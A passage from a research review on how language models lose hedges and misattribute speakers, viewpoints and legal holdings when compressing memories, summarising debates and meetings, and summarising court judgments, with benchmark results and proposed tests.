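With Claude Haiku 4.5, the qualification survived in 30.3% of cases with labelled fields and 14.4% with brackets. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56.1% and 40.8%. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction before testing them and found almost the same advantage for labels with Haiku, 15.6 percentage points. Labels did better than brackets for 38 of the new claims and worse for one.

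Compression can also remove a whole claim instead of only its hedge. At the 25-word limit, Haiku left out about half of the claims, which loses information but doesn't mislead anyone about who said what. The more harmful outcome, a claim stored as bare fact, occurred in 28% of cases with brackets and 11% with labels.

Labelled fields differ from brackets in several ways, so Kwon tested the changes separately. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the survival rate. Rows that begin with "then" build on the row above, and the others start from the version in brackets.

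| Change | Result | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the brackets | Trade collapsed. Per Dana Orr; unconfirmed. | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Then use full sentences | Trade collapsed. This came from Dana Orr. It is unconfirmed. | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Use separate lines | Trade collapsed / from Dana Orr / unconfirmed | +6.1 | +2.5 |
| Then add labels | Trade collapsed / SOURCE: Dana Orr / CERTAINTY: unconfirmed | +9.7 | +12.8 |
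| Add an irrelevant sentence | Trade collapsed (per Dana Orr; unconfirmed). Filed with the rest. | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels helped both models, but extra length did not. Extra length seemed to harm Sonnet's results, but this is doubtful because the effect became a gain when Kwon scored the memories with a word list instead of a model. The word list showed no benefit from labels, but it did not count many of the labels' values as hedges.

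Full sentences worked about as well as labelled fields overall, though the study was too small to show that they are equally good. A news summary made of labelled fields would be tiresome to read, so it could give the attribution its own sentence instead. Kwon tested only short notes and two models from one company. The advantage was small when the compressor could write more, and an earlier test with ten claims about office work found no clear effect.

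### Comparing the remedies

Storing the original words preserves every hedge, but it uses the space that compression is supposed to save. It also helps only if the later reader pays attention to the hedges. When agents read one of the remarks about Alice word for word, Claude Sonnet declined to decide, but the other four models approved as many requests as they had with a flat record.

An easier remedy is to tell the model that writes the memories to keep hedges, attributions and signs of when something was said. In *Manufactured Confidence*, this instruction cut wrong approvals based on hedged hearsay from 45% to 10%. Confident statements stayed confident, so the agent could still act on them. Some hedges were still lost.

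Another option is to compare each memory with its source before storing it. *FACTWASH* does this mainly with word lists, which found 94% of negations in text written by other people but only 49% of attributions. English has many more ways to attribute a claim than to negate one. On a smaller sample, asking a language model whether each sentence contained an attribution raised the share found from 45% to 60%.

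A missing hedge can be restored to a note and then lost again when the note is next compressed. In a pilot with ten notes, a checker prompted a model to repair eight. The model put the qualification back in brackets in four of them, and the next round of compression removed all four. In the other four it used a labelled line, and three of those survived. The repairs didn't change the final verdict on any of the memories.

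Warning an agent about its memory is a poor substitute for keeping the hedge in the record. Adding an "unverified" tag to a confident record had little or no effect on some models. When Kwon told agents not to trust the memory at all, they escalated every request, even when the memory was correct. Giving agents a second, reliable source worked much better, but an agent doesn't always have one.

A simple program can check whether labelled fields are filled in, but it can't always tell whether they are right, and a rumour labelled "asserted" would be worse than a rumour with no label. The format also did poorly on claims whose sources disagreed. In one note, the sales team said that the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin. Fitting both into one source field produced the kind of crowded phrase that the labels were supposed to replace. Across these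 seven claims, labels helped Haiku somewhat and Sonnet hardly at all. A format with room for several sources might do better, but Kwon has not tested one.

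## Can models keep speakers and sides apart in debates and meetings?

A transcript puts a name beside every speech, which should make attribution easier than it is in a newspaper essay. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models usually named the right speaker. But they left out many people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and they sometimes reported a suggestion as a decision. Nobody seems to have directly tested how models handle a speaker who argues the other side's case before answering it.

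### Speaking for the other side

Suppose the council holds a public meeting about Mill Street. Dana Orr says the closure has killed trade. Councillor Amir Reyes replies, "Let me put that case properly. Builders need to park at the door. Turn them away once and they'll go to the retail park for good. I accept that Ms Orr's own sales fell. But repairs shut the main road in the same months, so I'd keep the cars out." Councillor Pat Hale says they could perhaps look at it again in the summer, and the meeting moves on. A summary could go wrong in at least four ways.

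| Sentence in the summary | Error |
|---|---|
| Reyes warned that builders would go to the retail park for good. | Credits Reyes with the case he was answering |
| Hale said that the closure had killed trade. | Names the wrong speaker |
| The closure has killed trade. | States as fact what Orr said |
| The council agreed to review the closure in the summer. | Turns a suggestion into a decision |

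The first error is the hardest to catch because Reyes did say those words. The label "Reyes" applies to his whole speech, and only "Let me put that case properly" shows that the next two sentences are a steelman. His remark about Orr's sales also helps her side, but it is a real concession, so a summary should attribute it to him.

*Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation* (2020) points out that people in an argument often report what others said to support their own case. A model therefore can't keep speakers and sides apart by ignoring everything a speaker attributes to someone else.

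Competitive debates add another difficulty because the organisers assign the sides. A student who argues that technology is ethically neutral may believe the opposite. It is accurate to write that her team argued for neutrality, but the transcript gives no evidence of what she thinks.

Some errors happen before a language model reads the transcript, when speech recognition software works out who is talking and what they say. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) notes that a missing word only loses information, whereas a word attributed to the wrong speaker can make that person appear to have made someone else's commitment. If the software puts Hale's name on Orr's speech, a summary that follows the transcript exactly will still attribute Orr's statements to Hale.

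### Wrong speakers and lost viewpoints

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) classified the errors models make when summarising conversations. They had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and trained annotators checked each summary for ten kinds of error. Two of the ten concern attribution. In speaker misattribution, the summary swaps or misnames the speakers. In viewpoint distortion, it presents what somebody said as a fact.

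In one of their examples, a person and an assistant discuss a steak and mushroom recipe. The person says that a recipe sounds yummy, so attributing this opinion to the assistant in a summary would be a misattribution. The assistant says that it is looking up a recipe online. Summarising this as "The assistant began looking up a recipe" is a viewpoint distortion, because the summariser knows only that the assistant said so.

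Viewpoint distortion appeared in 20.8% of the summaries, often near the start. People tend to open by explaining why they want help, and the summaries repeated these explanations as facts. Speaker misattribution was counted among the errors that invent or alter content, and most kinds of error in this group appeared in roughly 15% to 30% of the summaries. About 24% of the summaries had an error from this group at the level of speakers or turns, so speaker misattribution appeared in at most about 24%.

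Ramnath and colleagues then tested whether four other models could find the errors. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, which is the average of a model's accuracy on summaries with the error and its accuracy on summaries without it. Guessing would score 50.

| Error | What the summary does | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | Swaps or misnames speakers | 70.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 58.7 |
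| Viewpoint distortion | States what was said as fact | 78.0 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 57.4 |
| Wrong turn sequence | Puts turns in the wrong order | 78.4 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Missed turn | Leaves out a turn | 82.9 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 54.8 |
| Wrong linking | Joins details that don't belong together | 68.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Changed meaning | Alters what a speaker meant | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |
| Extrinsic conversation | Invents something a speaker said | 62.8 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 |
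| Extrinsic context | Adds an outside explanation | 72.9 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 63.5 |

Three of the judges found misattributed speakers fairly well, but only GPT-5 was much better than chance at spotting viewpoint distortion in a summary. False alarms may partly explain the weak results on distortion. Each judge labelled sentences separately, and a summary counted as faulty if the judge flagged any sentence in it. A judge that wrongly flagged 10% of sentences would wrongly mark 34% of accurate four-sentence summaries as faulty (1 − 0.9⁴). Claude scored 76.1 on viewpoint distortion when the researchers counted single sentences instead of whole summaries, which fits this explanation.

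Whether viewpoint distortion matters depends on how people use the summary. Ramnath and colleagues consider it acceptable when little is at stake, but a problem in cases such as a record of a client's conversation with a bank. Some earlier researchers didn't count it as an error.

None of the ten categories quite covers the mistake about Reyes. The summary names the person who spoke the words, so it has not swapped speakers. The nearest category is probably "changed meaning", on which every judge scored close to chance. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges tolerated more change than the annotators did. The conversations they studied had only two participants, labelled "Human" and "Assistant", who were mostly exchanging information, so they are an easier case than a public meeting.

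### Scoring a summary speaker by speaker

A program that compares a summary with its source as a whole can miss that the summary credits a view to the wrong speaker. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, show this with an invented debate about office spending. John supports buying more doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The researchers scored four summaries of the debate with BERTScore and with ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words. The last column shows their own method.

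| Summary | BERTScore, whole text | ROUGE-2, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

The two standard scores, BERTScore and ROUGE-2, both rank the accurate paraphrase last, below a summary that reverses two people's opinions. BERTScore matches each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other. Swapping "John" and "Paul" leaves almost every word with a good match, while a paraphrase introduces many words that match less closely. ROUGE-2 penalizes paraphrasing even more because it counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and new wording breaks up those pairs.

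The alternative method rebuilds each speaker's contribution from the summary alone. A separate model, Qwen3, receives the summary and a name and extracts everything the summary attributes to that person, such as the issues they raised and the positions they took. BERTScore then compares this reconstruction with the person's original speech, and the final score is the average over all *n* speeches:

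*score = (1/n) × sum of BERTScore(original speech, reconstruction)*

If the summary swaps John's and Paul's opinions, the program compares Paul's opinion with John's speech and the score falls. If the summary never mentions Ringo, his reconstruction is empty and scores zero. The method depends on Qwen3 extracting the right material, so three people checked 30 of its extractions and judged them accurate 96% of the time.

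The new score puts the four summaries in a sensible order, although the paraphrase scores only 0.06 higher than the swapped version in this one toy case. The score would also fail when a speaker steelmans the other side. A reconstruction that says Reyes is worried about builders parking would match part of Reyes's speech, so this wrong summary could score well.

### Who disappears from a parliamentary debate

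Cunningham and colleagues used this score to test five models on 50 debates from the European Parliament in 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. They chose old debates because the parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts.

To measure the effect of speaking order, they fitted a curve to each model's scores:

*score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + cx²))*

Here *x* runs from 0 at the start of the debate to 1 at the last speech. For Claude Sonnet 4, the published values are *a* = −0.174, *b* = −4.410 and *c* = 3.311. Halfway through the debate, the sum in brackets is −1.551, which gives a score of 0.17. The table shows the scores these curves imply for summaries the model wrote from a single prompt and for those it wrote in stages.

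| Model | Single prompt: first | Middle | Last | In stages: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

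With a single prompt, the Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 represented speakers much more evenly. These results resemble the "lost in the middle" pattern in other long texts, but here some politicians' whole contributions were missing.

An instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't reduce the effect of speaking order in any model. With GPT-5, it lowered every speaker's score, including that of a speaker in the middle, from 0.42 to 0.28.

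Working in stages helped more. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings for issues, positions, arguments and proposals. It then combined the material under each heading, and finally merged the results. This evened out the speakers' scores in every model, partly by lowering the first speaker's score in GPT-5 and the Claude models. The middle stage seems necessary. When Phi-4 skipped it and merged the separate summaries directly, the last speaker's score rose to 0.55 and the middle speaker's stayed at 0.08.

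A speaker's language and party also affected how faithfully the models represented them, though less than speaking order did. The Claude models represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and working in stages helped little. The gap remained even when the models read official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations had already lost information, since the parliament often translated through a third language. Their similarity measure may also work less well for smaller languages.

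The Claude models represented left-of-centre parties better than other parties, and so did Phi-4 when it worked in stages. The difference came mainly from how much of each speech the summaries included, rather than from false claims about what speakers had said. The researchers scored an omitted speaker as entirely free of false claims, so a model that leaves people out looks less likely to misrepresent them.

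### Objections and decisions in meetings

Meeting assistants answer questions about a transcript, such as who opposed a proposal or what the team decided. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that these assistants get wrong. They used 20 English transcripts of product design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions.

Their search runs in rounds of ten questions:

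1. A planning model chooses what kinds of reasoning to test, based on which kinds caused errors earlier.
2. Another model reads the transcript and writes questions that a participant might naturally ask.
3. The assistant answers them.
4. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness, without knowing why the question was chosen. A score of 3 or below on either counts as a failure.

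On five transcripts, this search found failures in 7.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% when the planner chose at random. Across all 20 transcripts, the failure rate was 5.2% for GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. These rates are probably higher than users would see, because the search concentrates on difficult questions.

Khairy and colleagues sorted the 1,049 failures into eight types. Multiplying each type's share by the model's failure rate gives the approximate number of failures of that type per 1,000 questions. The table shows the five types most relevant to tracking who said or meant what.

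| Type of failure | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident paraphrase of vague words | 15 | 25 | 43 |
| Statement, proposal or objection given to the wrong person | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Tentative talk presented as a decision | 4 | 18 | 19 |
| Invented tasks or deadlines | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong reason for someone's position | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Across all three models, misattributed speakers made up 16.0% of the failures and overstated decisions 13.4%. Khairy and colleagues don't count objections separately from other misattributed statements. Attributing an objection to the wrong person is especially misleading, though, because it makes a supporter look like an opponent and hides who needs convincing.

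Overstated decisions involve a different kind of attribution, in which the assistant presents one person's idea as the position of a whole group. For example, Hale suggests a summer review, and the assistant reports that the council agreed to one. The report may use nearly the same words as Hale, just as a compressed note can keep a claim but lose its hedge. The confident paraphrases are similar. A speaker says something ambiguous, like "this is too great", and the assistant settles on one meaning that the transcript doesn't support.

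The table shows that GPT-5.2-chat invented tasks about as often as GPT-4.1 did. Invented tasks made up a larger share of its failures than of the other two models' failures only because it made fewer errors of other kinds. Khairy and colleagues nevertheless call invented tasks its distinctive failure.

Informal meetings caused the most failures. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 7.0% of questions about product design meetings and 3.4% of those about parliamentary sessions, where people take turns and speak formally. However, 41% of the parliamentary failures were severe, compared with 22% of the product design failures.

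The judge seems to be good at noticing wrong speakers. When the researchers deliberately swapped a speaker in 95 correct answers, it caught 93 of the swaps. This result isn't directly comparable with the roughly 70% that the best judges scored in DIAL-SUMMER, because it ignores false alarms and because deliberate swaps may be easier to notice than natural errors. On a separate set of good, weak and deliberately damaged answers, the judge found 81% of the failures, and 85% of the answers it flagged were real failures.

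Better models should make fewer of these errors, but some questions were hard for every model tested. Khairy and colleagues gave the 1,047 distinct failures to the three OpenAI models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, and all five failed on 124. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2, so it is unclear how many of the 124 are still difficult.

### Tests of sides and restated opponents

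Earlier work on debates focused on identifying which side a speech supported. For *ORCHID*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2023) collected 1,218 Chinese competitive debates and labelled each speech as for or against the motion. They labelled rounds in which both teams spoke as mixed, partly because software for separating the voices was right less than 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 chose the correct label for 82.2% of speeches when given no examples and 88.7% when given three.

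These scores don't show that GPT-3.5 could recognise when a speaker was restating an opponent's argument. Each speech, on average more than 1,200 Chinese characters long, has a single label based on the speaker's team. A speaker for the motion might spend a third of a speech on the other team's argument, and a model could still get the label right from the rest.

Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 summarise each side separately. Human raters gave the best method's summaries 4.6 out of 5 for each side, compared with 4.3 when it summarised both sides together. Separating the teams may therefore help, though the tasks were not identical. The reference summaries were lightly edited versions of each team's closing speech, which sometimes introduced new arguments.

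A German project came closer to identifying views inside a speech. In *Speaker Attribution in German Parliamentary Debates with QLoRA-adapted Large Language Models*, Bornheim, Grieger and colleagues (2023) finetuned Llama 2 70B on speeches from the Bundestag. The model learned to find words that introduce speech or thought, such as "know", then to mark whose speech or thought it was and what it contained. It reached an F1 of 81.3 on the whole task, and 89.1 on the second step when given the correct introducing words. The scoring gave partial credit for overlapping words, so these figures aren't comparable with those for FactBank. The approach also relies on a word that introduces the view, which is missing from "Turn them away once and they'll go to the retail park for good" in Reyes's speech.

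The most relevant evidence on concessions comes from written arguments. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested whether models could identify which side a text supported. Some texts on legalising cannabis first mentioned health risks or high taxes, then argued strongly for legalisation, and models often classified them as opposing it. All the models failed on the same 34 inputs, 20 of which conceded a point before rebutting it. This suggests that an opening concession misleads models, but 20 out of 34 is hard to interpret without knowing how common this structure was among the texts that models classified correctly.

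People can label steelmen consistently enough to write rules for them. *Argument Collapse* (2026) has a scheme for labelling essay paragraphs in which a "counterclaim" presents an opposing view without taking a stance against it. Under the rules, such a paragraph should not be labelled as support merely because the author refutes it later. Rebuttals and concessions are separate categories, a distinction that a summary of Reyes's speech also needs to make.

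No published test appears to apply such labels to transcripts and check whether a model credits the speaker with the restated view. ORCHID's debates would be a good place to start, because each team's side is fixed. If a speaker for the motion states an argument against it, the speaker must be restating it, conceding it or setting it up to answer. Annotators could mark these passages without guessing what any student believed, and researchers could then check which team a model's summary credits with each argument.

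## Can models tell a court's holding from a dissent or a party's argument?

A judgment states the court's decision, but it also contains the losing side's claims, often restated in the judge's own words. Legal research tools that American lawyers used in 2024 sometimes reported such claims as the law. No published benchmark seems to measure how often current models mistake a dissent for the court's decision.

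### Who speaks in a judgment, and who makes law

A judge who writes for a court usually describes the parties' arguments and the lower court's ruling, discusses earlier cases, and then gives the court's answer. Other judges may add separate opinions. In American courts, these statements have different legal effects.

| Voice | Role | Does it make law? |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Argues for a result | No |
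| Lower court | Decided the case earlier | Not on any point the higher court reverses |
| Majority | Decides the case and gives reasons | Yes, its holding binds lower courts |
| Concurrence | Agrees with the result, often for other reasons | Usually not, unless no single opinion has a majority |
| Dissent | Disagrees with the result | No |
| Earlier case | Supplies a rule that the court may follow, overrule or find irrelevant | Only if it still binds the court |

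The majority's holding is the legal conclusion on which it decides the case. The majority's other remarks may persuade later judges but do not bind them. When most of the judges agree on a result but no single opinion has majority support, the leading opinion is a plurality, and lower courts usually follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result.

A federal appeals court's 2023 decision in *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* shows what can go wrong. The case concerned Section 3583, the federal statute on supervising people after prison.

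| Voice | Position on Section 3583 |
|---|---|
| The defendant | The statute is unconstitutional |
| The Supreme Court in *Haymond* (2019), an earlier case | One specific application of the statute was unconstitutional |
| The appeals court | The defendant's challenge fails, and *Haymond* is different |

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) lists ten examples of errors by Westlaw's AI research tool. In one, the tool reported that a court had recognised a statute as unconstitutional, but that claim appears in the opinion as an argument the court rejected. A lawyer who trusted the tool would have cited a real case for the opposite of what the court decided.

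### What legal research tools got wrong in 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. Each product searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The sellers had promoted this design as a way to stop the model from making up law.

The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions they knew the tools would fail. Eighty were general research questions, 70 were about particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. Between March and May 2024, they asked the tools the questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it included a false statement or cited a source that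 didn't support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, without a database, hallucinated more often than any of the legal research tools. Westlaw's high rate may be partly due to the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers contain more statements, and one false statement was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination.

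These rates cover every kind of error, so they don't show how often the tools attributed a position to the wrong source. But in at least five of the ten Westlaw examples, the tool credited a court with a position that belonged to a party or that a higher authority had overturned. *Old Rock* is one, and the table shows the other four.

| Case | What the tool reported | Whose position it was |
|---|---|---|
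| *Bragg v. Linden Research* | The court recognised players' full rights in digital content they made for a game | The defendant, which had announced that it would recognise them |
| *Chizmar v. Mackie* | Alaska's Supreme Court opposed damages for emotional harm without physical injury | The trial court, which the Supreme Court reversed |
| *Doo v. Packwood* | The court found a ban on running a grocery store potentially unenforceable | The trial court, which the appeals court reversed |
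| *Washington Legal Foundation* | The appeals court held that using the interest on clients' money was automatically a "taking" of property | A panel of that court, which a larger group of its judges overruled |

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate different failures, so five in ten is not an estimate of how common such errors were. Still, the examples show that retrieving the right document doesn't prevent these errors. In *Bragg*, the tool had a real case and nearly the right words but attributed them to the wrong speaker.

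Lexis+ AI made related errors. It described a rule on searching vehicles as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned the rule. In another answer it described a Missouri statute against sleeping on state land without mentioning that the case it cited had struck the statute down.

Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without naming the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool generated the text first and then withheld citations that its database had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers removed the citation but left the overruled rule in the answer, much as the memory products dropped the source of the claim about Alice's promotion but kept the claim.

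### What later court cases add

The figures above are out of date. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, and no one seems to have publicly repeated the study on the current products. Later evidence about those products is mostly indirect, and some of it comes from courts that caught lawyers filing false citations.

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer appealed a sentence increase his client had received for leading others in drug trafficking. He admitted that his office had drafted the brief with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw AI product, and that he had not properly checked the result. The brief cited *Washington* as a case in which the court reversed a similar increase, when the court had upheld it. It also cited *Anthony*, in which the court did cancel an increase, but for a reason unrelated to this appeal. The brief's quotations from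 these two real cases were fabricated.

The judges cited the Stanford study and warned that lawyers must check even tools from trusted companies. They removed the lawyer from the case and denied him payment for the appeal. The brief shows that a misstated holding could still get from a specialist tool into a court filing in late 2025 or early 2026, though one brief can't show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes.

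Three weeks earlier, the same court had punished two other lawyers for more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact, which Judge Bush (2026) lists in an appendix to *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*. One brief claimed it was settled law that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements of fact, and cited *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. But the plurality in *Alvarez* rejected the idea that false speech is generally unprotected. The three dissenting justices took a view closer to the brief's, so the claim could have come from the dissent, but Bush doesn't trace its source.

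Another entry in the appendix looks more like a losing argument mistaken for the court's holding. The lawyers cited *Kent State* as upholding a denial of legal fees because the paperwork was inadequate. The court had actually upheld an award of fees and rejected an argument that poor documentation should prevent any award.

*Whiting* does not establish that a model made these errors. The court ordered the lawyers to say whether they had used generative AI, but instead of answering, they attacked the order as invalid. Bush discusses AI in general and compares the penalties with those other courts have imposed for misusing it, but the court never found that these lawyers used it. It fined each of them $15,000 and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and twice its costs, because a lawyer is responsible for a false citation whatever its origin.

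*Farris* nevertheless lists *Whiting* as an example of an "artificial-intelligence misstep", which is a stronger claim than *Whiting* itself made. So even experienced judges writing about accurate citation can drop a qualification when they shorten an earlier opinion to a few words.

### Summaries of Korean and Swiss judgments

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests models on four tasks from Korean courts: summarising judgments, choosing relevant precedents, identifying legal issues and analysing evidence. For each of its 1,414 items, a model must classify a prepared statement about a legal text as acceptable or not. The false statements contain planted errors of particular kinds, and three attorneys checked the items.

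The benchmark covers 13 models and eight kinds of risk. The table shows scores for five of the models, calculated by averaging F1 for the "yes" answers and F1 for the "no" answers and converted to a scale of 0 to 100. For "Leading prompts", the model had to answer correctly under both a neutral instruction and one suggesting a position, such as support for a lower court that the higher court had overruled.

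| Model | All eight risks | Invented content | Missing content | Leading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 53.3 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.1 | 88.3 | 50.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.1 | 88.9 | 47.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 84.3 | 48.7 | 69.2 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 34.2 | 33.1 | 33.1 | 36.1 |

Models were much better at rejecting invented content than at noticing important omissions. Across all models, average scores were highest for summaries, at 69.9, and lowest for choosing precedents, at 53.4.

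Three models made different mistakes about the same Korean Supreme Court decision. The court had found a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the mental capacity to agree to it. It had also rejected the appeals court's reasoning and sent the case back.

- A.X-3.1-Light accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court sustained the lower court's reasoning.
- Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that gave the right conclusion but left out the Supreme Court's answer to the lower court.
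- GPT-4o accepted a summary which argued that a different outcome would have been more balanced, an opinion that belonged to the summary and not to the court.

A.X-3.1-Light confused one court with another, but its mistake is weak evidence about how models read judgments. If half the statements were true, a model that answered "yes" every time would score about 33, which is what A.X-3.1-Light scored on invented content, so it may have accepted nearly everything. The benchmark also groups this error with false case numbers and made-up facts under invented content, so even GPT-5.4's score of 93.3 doesn't separately measure the ability to tell two courts apart.

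The role a lawyer gives a model can also influence its summary. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 decisions of Switzerland's highest court. The prompts cast the model as a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side, or gave it no role. The summaries tended to favour content that suited the model's role, even when the prompt asked for balance.

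In one early check, another model rated o1's summaries for bias from 0 to 10. Summaries written as a judge averaged about 6.5, and those written as a party's lawyer scored only about half a point higher. The lawyer prompts also asked for arguments that supported the client, so the user had requested some selectivity. That selectivity becomes a problem if someone later reads the summary as a neutral account of what the court decided.

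### Can models catch a misstated holding?

Models might be able to find misleading citations written by other models. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, built a benchmark for this after identifying more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations. They also asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. The share of citations that were invented, or that paired one case's name with another's reference, fell from about 25% in GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% in a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% in GPT-5.1. These figures don't count real cases cited for something they don't support.

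The benchmark includes such cases. One part consists of 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers planted errors in half of them. The other part has 300 statements of a case's main holding that older models wrote from memory. Only 42 were right. The models that checked these passages could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The table shows the percentage of each kind of error that three of these models found, and how many of the passages they flagged were wrong.

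| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found: citation to a case that doesn't exist | 100.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Found: name and reference from different cases | 100.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 |
| Found: altered quotation | 95.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 |
| Found: real case, misrepresented content | 83.2 | 66.4 | 60.3 |
| Found: wrong page number | 52.8 | 3.6 | 18.9 |
| Flagged passages that were wrong | 40.8 | 76.1 | 16.9 |

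GPT-5 found the most errors, but most of the passages it flagged were fine. Claude Code, which used its own search software, missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms. Results on page numbers were poor partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering.

The benchmark therefore separates invented cases from real cases whose content a brief misrepresents. It has no category for briefs that present a real case's dissent or a party's argument as the holding, and its results may not carry over to that error. To create misrepresentations, Liu and colleagues had a model change the meaning of claims. In one excerpt, officials who had acted under a District of Columbia statute now acted under the Eighth Amendment. A checker who searches the opinion will find nothing to support that change, but will find the exact words of a dissent that a brief quotes as the holding.

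A published record of GPT-5's work shows how a model could mistake a dissent for the court's holding. GPT-5 was checking two phrases that a brief quoted from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, a Supreme Court case. One web result was a concurring opinion that quoted the majority. GPT-5 correctly accepted the quotations, but it noted only that the phrases appeared in the case and suited the context, not which justice wrote them. In another case, the phrases could have come from a dissent.

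### How to test majority against dissent

The closest existing tests don't measure whether a model can tell whose view a sentence in a judgment expresses. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) trained and tested older models on 19,927 opinions from New Mexico, about half of them dissents. Those models sorted whole opinions into majority and dissent, which is easier than attributing a single sentence. *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (2024) asks models who wrote the majority opinion in a named case, which tests memory.

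In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 489 Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion for the court and one dissent. For 110 of these, law-trained annotators confirmed that the two opinions gave opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. Models then read both opinions and labelled the legal philosophy in each. They agreed with the annotators almost as often as the annotators agreed with one another, which suggests that models can distinguish two opposed opinions when given them as separate texts. However, the researchers did not ask the models to identify which opinion was the law.

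In their study, ten models also chose the court's answer 91% of the time when they saw only the facts and the question, with neither opinion. The models may have remembered who won. Older models did far worse on disguised cases in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), which used 500 federal appeals that the judges had decided by two votes to one. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case with new names and an equally strong argument for each side, and other models then picked a winner. GPT-4o agreed with the real court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%, all close to chance. The two studies used different models and courts, so memory may not explain the whole gap, but a test on famous cases under their real names can't rule out that models are remembering the outcome.

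The 500 split appeals would be a good basis for a direct test. The existing summaries wouldn't work, because they hide which side won and merge the judges' reasoning with the parties' arguments. Researchers would have to return to the original decisions, which are free to use, and could proceed as follows:

1. Take the majority opinion and the dissent from each case and change the names, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did.
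2. Write a yes-or-no question that the two opinions answer in opposite ways, and have lawyers check it.
3. Pick out sentences that state the holding, the dissent's view, the losing party's argument and any lower court ruling that the majority reversed.
4. Ask the model what the court held and, in separate conversations, who stands behind each sentence.
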